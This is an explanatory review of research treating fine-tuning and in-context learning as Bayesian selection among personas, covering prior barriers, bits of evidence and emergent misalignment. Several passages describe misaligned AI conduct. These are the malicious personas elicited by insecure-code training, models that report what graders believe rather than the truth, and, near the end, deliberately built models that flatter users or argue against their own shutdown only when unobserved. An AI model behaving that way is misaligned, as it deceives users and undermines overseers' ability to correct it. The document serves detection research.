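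*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its parameters. The formula has one term for each concept's prior and others for how well each concept predicts the examples. The paper fits it to curves showing how a model's predictions improve as the prompt gets longer.

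The first experiments used small models trained on artificial sequences from five equally common sources, so the fitted priors should have been equal. They were noisy but roughly equal. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve and used to predict the rest, the formula had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best formula.

On seven instruction-tuned models of the Llama and Gemma families, the Bayesian formula fitted no better than formulas not based on Bayes' rule. A good fit therefore only weakly supports the claim that a model combines a prior with evidence, and the fitted "prior" may be just a number that describes the curve.

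Arora and colleagues fitted Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. If we accept the fitted numbers, tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but the tuned model still produced it when the prompt contained enough examples. The prior odds in the equation belong to whichever model receives the examples. If post-training has made a persona less likely, prior odds inferred from how many examples a chatbot needs will understate how readily the pretrained model would have produced that persona.

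### An upper bound, and when it is useful

A count does limit how unlikely the persona can have been. Call the rival's initial lead, in bits, the target's prior disadvantage. Odds of 1 to 1,000 are a disadvantage of about 10 bits. If the target has drawn level after n examples, their evidence must add up to the disadvantage, and the sum can't be more than n times the largest single piece of evidence:

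prior disadvantage ≤ n × largest evidence per example

Using this requires an upper limit on the evidence from an example. An example's probability under the target is at most 1, so the evidence can't exceed its surprisal under the rival, −log₂ P(example | rival) bits.

Suppose each example is a question with a yes or no label, and the rival gives each label a probability of one half. Each label can then provide at most one bit of evidence for the target over the rival. If the target becomes as probable as the rival after ten labels, it started at most 10 bits behind, with prior odds of at least 1 to 1,024. It started exactly 10 bits behind if it predicted every label correctly with certainty, because it then gained one full bit from each.

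Even a yes/no label can carry more than one bit if the rival gives a high probability to the other answer. For example, a helpful assistant might give only a 1% probability to agreeing that other people exist to be used. Each "yes" could then carry 6.6 bits, and ten of them could overcome a 66-bit disadvantage. But with only two possible answers, an experimenter can easily find the most bits each label could carry by reading the model's probabilities before training, since these are close to the rival's as long as the rival still dominates.

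The bound barely constrains the prior when the answers are long. A helpful assistant gives a tiny probability to any particular hundred-word answer because there are so many other ways to write one. If each answer can provide 100 bits of evidence, the bound allows a prior disadvantage of 1,000 bits after ten answers, or odds of 1 to a number with 302 digits. A thousand bits is enough to pick out one string from all possible strings of 125 eight-bit characters. A model that favoured no persona and spread its probability evenly over every description of that length would therefore satisfy the bound just as well as a model that already had a villainous persona.

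The ceiling overstates the evidence. A long answer is improbable mostly because of wording choices that a malicious and a helpful assistant would be about equally unlikely to make, and these cancel when we divide one probability by the other. One could estimate the real evidence by having the starting model score each answer twice, once under its ordinary prompt and once under a prompt that names the persona. This assumes that the persona in the prompt is the same one that fine-tuning would select. Coding-based measures also address the ceiling's overstatement, by counting bits instead of examples.

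The bound is also a reason to take OpenAI's reinforcement-learning result seriously, because it allows a much smaller disadvantage with scored answers than with the same number of written answers.

### The prior barrier theorem

A real model has far more than two concepts, and some examples distinguish between them better than others. In *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a result that allows for both. (This Virginia Tech-led work is separate from the OpenAI paper on the toxic persona.) They treat a concept as a rule that gives a probability to every answer y for every question x, and they assume that pretraining has given each concept θ some prior weight π(θ). Concepts within a chosen distance r of the target concept t count as close enough, and all the others are rivals.

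They define two quantities, using natural logarithms, so that one unit is about 1.44 bits:

- The prior barrier B(r) is the largest value of ln(π(θ) ÷ π(t)) among the rivals. It measures how far the best-supported rival is ahead of the target.
- The distinguishing evidence ε(r) is the average evidence per example against the rival that is hardest to tell from the target. The average is over questions from the fine-tuning set, with answers that the target would give.

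The theorem states that, after n examples, the total weight left on the rivals is at most

(1 ÷ m(r)) × exp(B(r) − n × ε(r) ÷ 8)

where m(r) measures how much prior weight lies very close to the target. The bound holds with any chosen probability short of certainty, provided n is above a threshold that grows with the variability of the evidence and with the number of distinguishable rivals. The barrier is fixed and the evidence grows with n, so the weight on the rivals eventually shrinks exponentially.

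The proof has three steps. First, for any single rival, the summed evidence is close to its average once n is large, because the theorem assumes a limit on how much evidence one example can provide. Second, the proof uses a finite set of representative rivals to cover all of them, which loses some of the evidence but leaves at least n × ε(r) ÷ 4 against every rival. Third, concepts very near the target also predict the examples slightly worse than the target does. Allowing for this subtracts another n × ε(r) ÷ 8, which leaves the n × ε(r) ÷ 8 that appears in the bound.

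Wang, Xu and colleagues call a concept a head case if no rival has more prior weight than the target, and a tail case if at least one does. To bring the weight on the rivals down to δ, it is enough in the head case to have

n ≥ (8 ÷ ε(r)) × ln(1 ÷ (m(r) × δ))

and in the tail case

n ≥ (8 ÷ ε(r)) × (B(r) + ln(1 ÷ (m(r) × δ)))

as long as n is also above the threshold. A tail concept therefore needs up to 8 × B(r) ÷ ε(r) more examples to get the same guarantee. Even a head concept needs some, since many rivals that are each weaker than the target can outweigh it together.

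These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. For the two personas in the table, the tail formula gives 44 and 42 examples when m(r) is 1 and δ is one half, but each persona becomes as probable as its rival after five. The formula overestimates partly because the factor of 8 is a by-product of the proof. The theorem also combines the prior of the best-supported rival with the evidence against the rival that is hardest to distinguish, even when these are different concepts.

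We can't use the theorem to infer a low barrier from a small count, because a model that learned a concept from five examples might have had either a low barrier or very informative examples. The theorem is more useful when learning fails. If we know ε(r), and the rivals still hold more than δ of the weight after many examples, then the barrier was probably higher than the formula allows for. When ε(r) is known, a large count can therefore set a lower limit on the prior disadvantage, just as a small one sets an upper limit.

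The experiments in *Overcoming Prior Barriers* test a method for choosing training data more than they test the theorem. B(r) and ε(r) can't be observed in a real model, so the method estimates both from the model's internal representations of text. To estimate the barrier, it checks whether the model's own answers resemble incorrect answers more closely than correct ones. To estimate the evidence, it makes the same comparison for each candidate training example. It then picks examples from a pool of about 300,000, favouring concepts with high estimated barriers. With 5,000 examples, Mistral-7B scored 51.5 on average across five benchmarks, against 50.6 for the best competing method. But dividing the examples equally among the five benchmarks, regardless of barriers, lowered scores by only 0.3 to 0.6 points across the models and budgets tested. The results therefore only weakly support the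 idea that prior barriers govern how many examples real fine-tuning needs.

### Concepts that no number of examples can separate

The theorem applies only if ε(r) is above zero, a condition called identifiability. If the target and a rival give the same probability to every training answer, each example provides zero bits of evidence for one over the other, so the odds between them do not change however many examples there are.

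Suppose a developer trains a model on answers that human graders have approved, hoping it will learn to do what is good for people. "Do what graders approve of" predicts the same answers, provided the graders never make a mistake. The two concepts predict different answers only where something harmful would look good to a grader. If the training data has no such case, it contains no evidence about which concept the model has learned.

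ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a version of the problem in which a model predicts what a security camera will show. The model may have detected tampering with the camera that a person watching the footage would miss. Developers want to train it to report this latent knowledge, but can check its reports only in situations that people understand. In those situations, "report what is true" and "report what a person would believe" give the same answers.

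*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay also published by Redwood Research, makes the general point that several quite different motivations, such as seeking reward or pursuing some long-term goal, would produce behaviour that scores well in training. That behaviour doesn't determine which motivation the model ends up with, so the result depends on what the essay calls implicit priors. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motivations that look identical in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the model is in use.

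Concepts probably overlap partially more often than completely. For example, 990 of 1,000 approved answers might fit both concepts equally well, while in the other ten the graders rejected a flattering answer they would normally have liked, because an expert had told them it was harmful. If each of those ten carries 3 bits, the whole set carries 30, an average of 0.03 bits per example. Saying that training took 1,000 examples would then be misleading, because all the information that distinguished the concepts came from ten of them.

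Emergent misalignment has the same structure. A malicious assistant and an assistant that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful both predict the insecure-code training examples well. The examples therefore quickly make both more probable relative to the ordinary Assistant, but do little to distinguish between them. The number of examples mostly reflects how many are needed to reject the ordinary Assistant. Which of the two replaces it depends on their prior odds.

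If a model trained only on insecure code becomes malicious on every subject, the equation implies that it gave the broad persona more prior weight than the narrow habit. This inference holds however many examples the change took, and the number of examples alone couldn't support it. Experiments with ambiguous training data rely on this reasoning. It also explains why adding ordinary chat to the training data hides the effect so well. Helpful chat is improbable for an assistant that is malicious everywhere but quite probable for one that is bad only at code, so it distinguishes the two concepts, which code alone doesn't do.

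### A test on personas

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the equation directly on personas, using examples in the prompt. They chose five personas that language models rarely adopt by default: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each example contained a statement, a question about whether the model would say it, and the answer that fitted the persona. The fitting answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't do well by always agreeing. After up to 128 examples, they measured how much probability the model assigned to the fitting answer for a new statement.

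They also steered the model, using as the direction its average internal activity on answers that fitted the persona minus its average activity on answers that didn't. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

where b stands for the prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so they treat it as a change to the prior.

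The formula predicts an S-shaped curve, because log odds that rise steadily translate into probabilities that change slowly at first, then rapidly, then level off. It also predicts that steering towards the persona should shift the whole curve left, so that the rapid change comes after fewer examples, and that steering away should shift it right. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched both predictions.

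Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it with some steering strengths left out, then predicting the model's answers at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The formula also predicts the number of examples at which the persona and its rival become equally likely, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossover points. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation for crossover points was 0.91.

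The crossover result is the more impressive one. When probabilities rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1, almost any formula that rises in the same place will correlate well with them. Predicting how far a given amount of steering will move that place is harder, and success supports the idea that the effects of steering and examples add on the log-odds scale.

In the simple equation, a hundred equally informative examples carry a hundred times the evidence of one. To match real curves, Bigelow and colleagues needed the exponent 1 − α, which makes the evidence grow more slowly. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would carry only ten times the evidence of one, and a persona that took four times as many examples as another would have only twice the other's prior disadvantage. The upper bound still holds, with the ceiling taken from the most informative example, but it loosens as the number of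 examples grows.

The fit doesn't show that pretraining supplied the personas. Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the same curves the formula describes and had no independent measure of the prior to compare it with. They also tested a task without a persona, in which the model labeled the sentiment of financial news with the labels swapped. The formula predicted these results almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96, though the model needed many more examples. An S-shaped curve that responds to steering is therefore not specific to personas the model already had.

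The formula also failed at high steering strengths, where the model's answers fell back to chance, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. It describes averages over many prompts better than individual prompts. With Llama-3.1-70B, a few examples were often enough to bring out a persona. The larger model could give these personas better prior odds or get more from each example, but we can't tell which from the number of examples alone.

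### Where the equation and real training come apart

For some networks, the equation follows from how they were trained. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study networks trained on sequences from a program that draws a hidden task at random and then generates a sequence from that task. The best possible predictor of such sequences updates the probability of each task by Bayes' rule, so a perfectly trained network would do exactly that, and a real one comes close. Nobody produced internet text this way from a known list of concepts, so for a language model the equation is a hypothesis about behaviour.

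There is direct evidence against the strict version of that hypothesis, even for prompts. If a Bayesian reader imagines further data drawn from its own predictions, it should not expect those predictions to drift in any particular direction, because if it did, it should already have changed them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this property, called the martingale property, and found violations. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink as it should with more data, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The equation can still be a useful approximation, as it was for Bigelow and colleagues, but small differences in fitted prior odds probably mean little.

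Fine-tuning is further from Bayes' rule than prompting is. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the training answers more probable. No step multiplies a prior by a likelihood. The prior barrier theorem assumes that fine-tuning ends at the Bayesian answer, rather than deriving this from how the parameters change.

Older research on neural networks gives the assumption some support. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often gradient descent reached a given solution with that solution's probability among randomly drawn networks that fit the data. The two agreed remarkably well, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent with a constant learning rate can approximate Bayesian inference, but only if the learning rate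 and the number of examples per step are chosen suitably.

Neither result is about selecting a persona in a pretrained language model, and both allow the outcome to depend on training settings that the equation omits. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of its default, most of the misalignment from the same insecure code disappeared. The prior odds and the examples were the same, so according to the equation the posterior odds should have been too. Multiplying the evidence by a factor for the learning rate could fix this, but the evidence per example would then depend on the learning rate as well as on the examples and the model.

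Repeated passes through the data cause a similar problem, because a Bayesian learns nothing from reading the same example again. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions, for 51,200 updates in every run. A model trained on 400 examples for 128 passes scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than one trained on 51,200 different examples for a single pass.

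Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their reasoning. Models trained for a single pass over the data finished in only 24% of attempts, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished attempt has no answer to mark. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that repetition strengthened a habit more than it added knowledge. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the full explanation as an open question.

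Repetition doesn't always beat new data. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that a few passes through a dataset are worth nearly as much as the same number of fresh datasets. The benefit then levels off, though this happens later for larger datasets. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replacing repeated examples with new ones, for the same total amount of training, improved the model's predictions of unseen answers in every comparison. Kopiczko and colleagues' models got worse at predicting unseen answers while they got better at solving problems, so the value of a repeated example depends on what one measures.

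To be safe, we can assume that each pass may count as fresh evidence and multiply the upper bound by the number of passes. Ten yes/no labels that carry one bit each allow a disadvantage of up to 10 bits after one pass and up to 1,000 bits after a hundred. After that many passes, the previously tight bound for short labels is as loose as the bound for long answers. A high learning rate might have a similar effect within a single pass.

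The best evidence for the equation comes from prompts, so applying it to fine-tuning also requires models to generalise similarly from both. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in a prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that models could generally apply it more flexibly when it was in the prompt. Fine-tuned models sometimes failed to draw simple inferences, such as reversing a stated relation. A persona that takes 50 examples to elicit in a prompt may therefore take a different number in fine-tuning, even if the examples are identical.

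*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It compares the two methods on artificial languages with known grammars, so an experimenter can control exactly what each example reveals. Prompting and fine-tuning favoured similar generalisations, but the similarity declined as the models learned the language better from more examples. If personas behave like these grammars, curves from prompts are a better guide to fine-tuning on a few dozen examples than on the thousands used in most emergent misalignment experiments.

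## Is it better to count bits than examples?

Two personas can each need five examples to become as likely as a rival, even though one started out a thousand times less likely than the other. Counting bits would distinguish the two cases, if someone can measure the bits in a real training run.

### Coding the answers one at a time

The usual way to count bits is to treat prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, a good code can transmit that answer in about −log₂ p bits to anyone who has the same model. An answer with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1% takes nearly seven. This code length is also the loss that fine-tuning reduces, so an ordinary training log already contains it.

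Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use code lengths to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. They imagine that Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Bob has the model she started from and the training questions, but not the answers. Alice could send him billions of parameters, but sending the answers takes fewer bits. She codes the first answer using the starting model's predictions, Bob decodes it with his copy, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. She codes the second answer using the updated model, and so on. By the end, Bob has everything he needs to reproduce her model. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the model's losses on the examples, each measured just before the model trained on that example.

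Some of those bits are of no further use to Bob. If there are a thousand equally good ways to word an answer, Alice spends about ten bits on saying which wording she used, and she would have to spend ten more on the next answer however much the model had learned. Donoway and colleagues remove this part by subtracting what the finished model would still need for the same number of new answers:

excess description length = total code length − n × final test loss

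Here n is the number of examples, and the final test loss is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Suppose two models train on the same eight yes/no questions, with these invented losses in bits:

| Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
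| Total code length | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 8 × final test loss of 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Excess description length | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Both models start at chance and end with equally good scores, so comparing their scores before and after training would not show that Model B absorbed about four times as much information.

Counting examples would also have revealed this difference, since model A needs two examples to reach a loss of 0.1 and model B needs seven. Bits are a better measure when some examples provide stronger evidence than others. If a model updates by Bayes' rule, the probability it gives to a whole set of answers is at least the target's prior weight times the probability the target gives them. Taking logarithms shows that the model's total code length exceeds the target's by at most −log₂(prior weight) bits, and by almost exactly that much once the model has settled on the target. The persona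 that started at odds of 1 to 1,000 therefore ends up with an excess description length of about 10 bits, and the one that started at 1 to 1,000,000 with about 20.

The measure also deals with two problems that made the upper bound on prior disadvantage so loose. A hundred-word answer may take hundreds of bits to send, but most of them encode wording that even the finished model can't predict, and the subtraction removes them. Repeated passes through the data add no bits, because Bob already has the answers and can repeat the training himself. Extra passes can raise the excess description length by lowering the final test loss, but they can't raise it above the total that Alice sent.

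### Random labels, many parts and format

Donoway and colleagues work through several artificial cases to show how the measure behaves. In the simplest, the labels are random. If there are k equally likely labels, each takes log₂ k bits to encode before training, and labels for new questions still take log₂ k bits afterwards. The excess is zero on average, however long the model is trained to memorise the training set. Experimenters can use this as a check, since shuffling the answers among the questions should reduce the measure to about zero. The check would fail for personas, because a malicious answer is still malicious when attached to the wrong question.

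Another case is a task made of K separate parts, where the model has to see an example of a part before it can do that part. If examples arrive at random and learning a part lowers the loss on it by Δ bits, the expected excess after n examples is about

K × Δ × (1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K))

With 100 parts worth one bit each, this comes to 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. The first few examples help little because a new question will probably concern a part the model hasn't seen. The average peaks when training has covered about 83 of the parts, then falls because most examples repeat a part already covered.

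Donoway and colleagues expect the bits absorbed per example to rise and then fall when fine-tuning teaches something new. When it elicits something the model already had, they expect the bits per example to fall from the start. This idea is attractive for personas because only a model without the concept of malice would have to learn robbery, contempt and bad medical advice separately.

But an existing concept can also produce the rise. Take the persona that started at odds of 1 to 1,000, and suppose that every example favours it by exactly 2 bits. After one example its probability is only 0.4%, so the model predicts new answers hardly better than before, and the excess is 0.01 bits. The excess reaches 1.4 bits per example after six examples and is back to 1.0 after ten. The curve rose only because the concept, which the model already had, started at such low odds. A rising curve therefore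 doesn't show that the concept was missing, though a curve that falls from the start suggests that a concept was close to dominating the model's predictions.

The total is more informative than the shape, since the model absorbs about 10 bits in learning this persona and 100 in learning the task with 100 parts. But a small total shows only that training added little, and training also adds little when a model learns to end every answer with "indeed".

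Format also causes trouble, because a model fine-tuned on mathematics may first have to learn to write "The answer is" before each answer. It learns this quickly, but the bits it absorbs can dominate the early part of the curve. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. This works for arithmetic, where the answer is a few digits, but a persona's malice is spread through the whole text. For personas, it might be better to run the same measurement on good answers in the same style, such as the correct answers that Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write, and compare the totals.

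### Can a yes/no label carry ten bits?

Donoway and colleagues' remaining case is meant to explain how a single example can be enough for elicitation. A model is uncertain which of m rules applies, then receives an example that fits only one of them. They argue that the example supplies log₂ m bits about the rule, even if its label is only a yes or a no. They consider it a common confusion to think that a binary label can provide at most one bit.

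Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and a question to which exactly one of them answers "yes". If the answer turns out to be "yes", only that rule survives, and the model's uncertainty falls from 10 bits to zero. But the model gave "yes" a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so Alice also has to spend 10 bits to send it. Nearly always, the answer will be "no", which rules out one candidate and is worth 0.0014 bits. The expected information is

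(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

With 1,024 possible rules, the most informative yes/no question splits them evenly, 512 against 512, and either answer gives exactly one bit. Finding the right rule therefore takes at least ten yes/no answers on average.

So a surprising label can carry ten bits, but labels can't carry that much on average. Donoway and colleagues go too far when they write that the mutual information between label and rule, which is this average, can reach log₂ m even when the label's entropy is small, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either quantity. Their formal proposition assumes that only one rule fits the observed label and that every possible label has equally many rules behind it. Both can be true only if there are as many labels as rules. With 1,024 rules, the label would need 1,024 possible values, which is enough to carry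 ten bits. Elsewhere they correctly state that a model can't absorb more generalisable information than the training data contains.

Elicitation from one example doesn't depend on the mistaken version. Once the model has identified the right rule, it may save up to a bit on every later yes/no question, so ten bits of training could save a thousand bits over the next thousand questions. An experimenter who knows the target rule can also guarantee the surprising ten-bit answer by choosing the one question that distinguishes that rule from the others.

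Excess description length doesn't count the information in Alice's choice of questions, because Bob has the questions before she sends anything. Picking 817 items from ten million, roughly what Ye and colleagues did for *LIMO*, can convey up to about 12,000 bits that the measure would miss. The true figure is surely much lower, because the team filtered by general standards of difficulty and quality.

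### Evidence from real models

Donoway and colleagues present theory in this work and preview experiments that they promise for a companion paper. That paper appears to be *Bits That Count* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), which applies the same measure to several model families. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably well, and that a few bits in a single example can often bring a model to a large fraction of its best performance. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions.

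A comparison like this could easily be circular if the researchers called a task "elicitation" because the model learned it quickly. The most useful experiment in the preview avoids this. Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, so they knew it was present. They then measured how much information the models needed to learn a related task. The earlier teaching cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and turned the rising curve into a falling one. This shows that the number of bits needed depends on what a model has already learned, at least in arithmetic.

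Applying the measure to emergent misalignment takes more care, because the test questions have to be of the same kind as the training questions. For a model trained on insecure code, it measures how much the model learned about insecure code, but the persona shift appears on other subjects. Even a test that mixed in those subjects might miss the shift. In Donoway and colleagues' analysis, a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions contributes only π × Δ bits per example, so a large change on 5% of the questions may barely change the result. For a persona, it would make more sense to record how many bits of training answers the model had received by the time its behaviour on unrelated questions changed.

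The result also depends on how the model trains, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two runs start from the same model and train on the same data, and the only difference is that one uses a tenth of the learning rate. The slower run's losses stay high for longer, so its total code length is larger. If both eventually reach the same test loss, the slower run also has the larger excess description length. The 10 and 20 bits for the two personas are what an ideal Bayesian would need, and gradient descent could need more. Only runs that use the same training method are comparable.

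The measure also does not describe what is inside the network. Donoway and colleagues point out that two models with similar values may have very different internal representations, and that a model may improve its predictions either by understanding a task or by exploiting a statistical regularity. In the persona case, a low value could come from either a model that had switched to a villain persona or one that had picked up a few villainous phrases.

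### The shortest program that does the job

A developer can adapt a model by training it on examples, writing a prompt, or changing some parameters directly, and counting examples can't compare these methods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale with what they call task complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. In the conditional version, the program can read a model's parameters without their counting toward its length.

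The programs in their experiments are Python scripts. Standard software libraries also don't count towards the length, but everything else does. One kind of script contains training examples, which it uses to fine-tune the model before answering. To keep the script short, they compress each batch of examples using the model's predictions at that point in training, much as Alice does for Bob. The script has to work on its own, so it must contain the questions as well as the answers, and its length therefore includes some of what Alice could send without it being counted. A second kind contains finished parameter changes, stored as a small LoRA adapter. A third contains a compressed prompt, which may include worked examples or a description of the task.

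On school mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. Researchers had cited these approaches separately as evidence for superficial alignment. They were therefore different ways to write a short program, each suited to a different length.

The programs are very short. One of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 78.4% on school mathematics problems. A photograph in ImageNet, a standard image collection, is about the same size. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for 72.2%. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations,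 from 22.63 to 34.43.

Some researchers have compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and presented this as a small amount of information. But for SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, that is about 3 billion bits, while the whole mathematics training set takes up about 30 million. Sending the data and training again would take about a hundredth as many bits.

These lengths are only upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. So although a short program proves that a little information is enough, failing to find one doesn't prove that more is needed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also can't measure how long a program would have to be without any model to draw on, so they can't say how much of the ability the model supplied. Premise 2 of the argument from few examples, that the behaviour would take far more information to specify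 from scratch, therefore remains an assumption here, although a very plausible one for school mathematics in ordinary English.

A rough substitute is to start from a network with random parameters. The best score on the mathematics problems was 1.1% with a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, compared with 67.6% with the pretrained version. The programs therefore relied on something the network had learned in pretraining.

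### Pretraining or post-training?

The same experiment compares pretrained and post-trained versions of two models, which is the comparison that matters most for the inference from a small count. The pretrained models often needed long programs to reach their best scores. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) for its best mathematics score and 25 million (3 megabytes) for its best score on following instructions. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 levelled off in mathematics only at about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). At 100,000 bits, the pretrained models were far below their best.

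Post-training greatly shortened the programs that the models needed. For the post-trained versions of both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, hardly improved scores further. Scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics for SmolLM3, but the reduction in program length was much larger. An experimenter who had only the post-trained SmolLM3 would see it do well after a kilobyte of adaptation and might credit pretraining, even though the pretrained version needed gigabytes to reach a lower score.

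Both models' post-training had included the training data for these very tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. They ran two further tasks to separate it out, and kept their general conclusion. This overlap strengthens the warning for anyone interpreting a small count, because developers seldom publish everything that went into post-training, and a model may already have been trained on something very close to the "new" task.

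Like the result in *LIMO*, most of the counts for persona shifts come from models that had already been post-trained, so they don't show how available the concepts were before post-training.

Arora and colleagues' fits suggest that post-training may even have made the concept of a malicious persona less available. To test this, one could fine-tune both checkpoints on the same examples of the same persona, with the same training method, and compare the results.

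### Limiting what training can write

A cruder way to limit the information is to let training change only a few parameters. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits, so training can transfer no more than that from the examples to the model, however many examples there are and however long they are. This answers the worry that a few long examples may contain a lot of information.

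*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Donoway, Joren and others, uses this method. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The relation between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

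"Up to half" describes the best cases, and part of any such gap may come from format, which takes very few bits to learn. Still, 1,600 bits are too few to hold much arithmetic or knowledge of science, so those parameters must have relied on abilities already in the network.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 7,500 school mathematics problems, using a version of LoRA that can train as few as one parameter. Training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%.

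Some of that gain is probably due to format, because the untrained model already scored 88.2% on these problems in another set of experiments in the same paper that used a different prompt format. The results on harder problems are therefore more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the untrained model scored 40.3, the 13-parameter version 50.1 and a fully trained version 55.2, so changing 208 bits produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training.

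The number of parameters needed also depends heavily on the training method. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on written solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, 13 parameters gave 83% and 120 gave 84%, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. They argue that a written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so training pushes the model to reproduce all of them, including the wording, and a tiny update has no room for that. A reward supplies at most one bit per answer, but that bit is about exactly what the experimenter wants. Both methods started from the same model, so what it learned in pretraining can't explain the difference. As with program length, only the smallest successful update tells us much about the model, and it gives an upper bound on the size needed.

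The result also depends on the starting model. With 196 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered 87% of the improvement from full training. The mathematics-specialised version, Qwen2.5-7B-Math, recovered only 29%, and 70% with twice as many parameters. Specialised training in a subject evidently doesn't guarantee that a tiny update will bring out the ability.

At the extreme, the training signal contains no information about the right answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning with random rewards as a probe of dormant ability. If no training decision depends on whether the answers are correct, changing the answer key would leave the training unchanged, so an improvement in the model's score can't have come from learning which answers were right. The model can still learn from the questions what kind of task to expect, and training on its own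 answers may strengthen habits it already had, but either would count as elicitation.

None of these results includes a case where the ability is known to be absent. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) include such controls and study behaviours closer to personas. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one flattered users by ignoring flaws in their reasoning, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control that always behaved well. Ten attempts to bring out the hidden behaviour by other means, such as supplying the first words of a bad answer, produced it equally often in these models and their controls.

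They then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the telltale prompt, updating only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster and more fully than its control. Both models in each pair were trained on the same 450 examples, so the difference came from the starting models.

The separation between the models depended on how many parameters Kane and colleagues trained. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when they trained 3% to 10% of the parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can thus succeed equally well whether or not a model already had the behaviour, so a researcher can't tell from that success alone whether it did.

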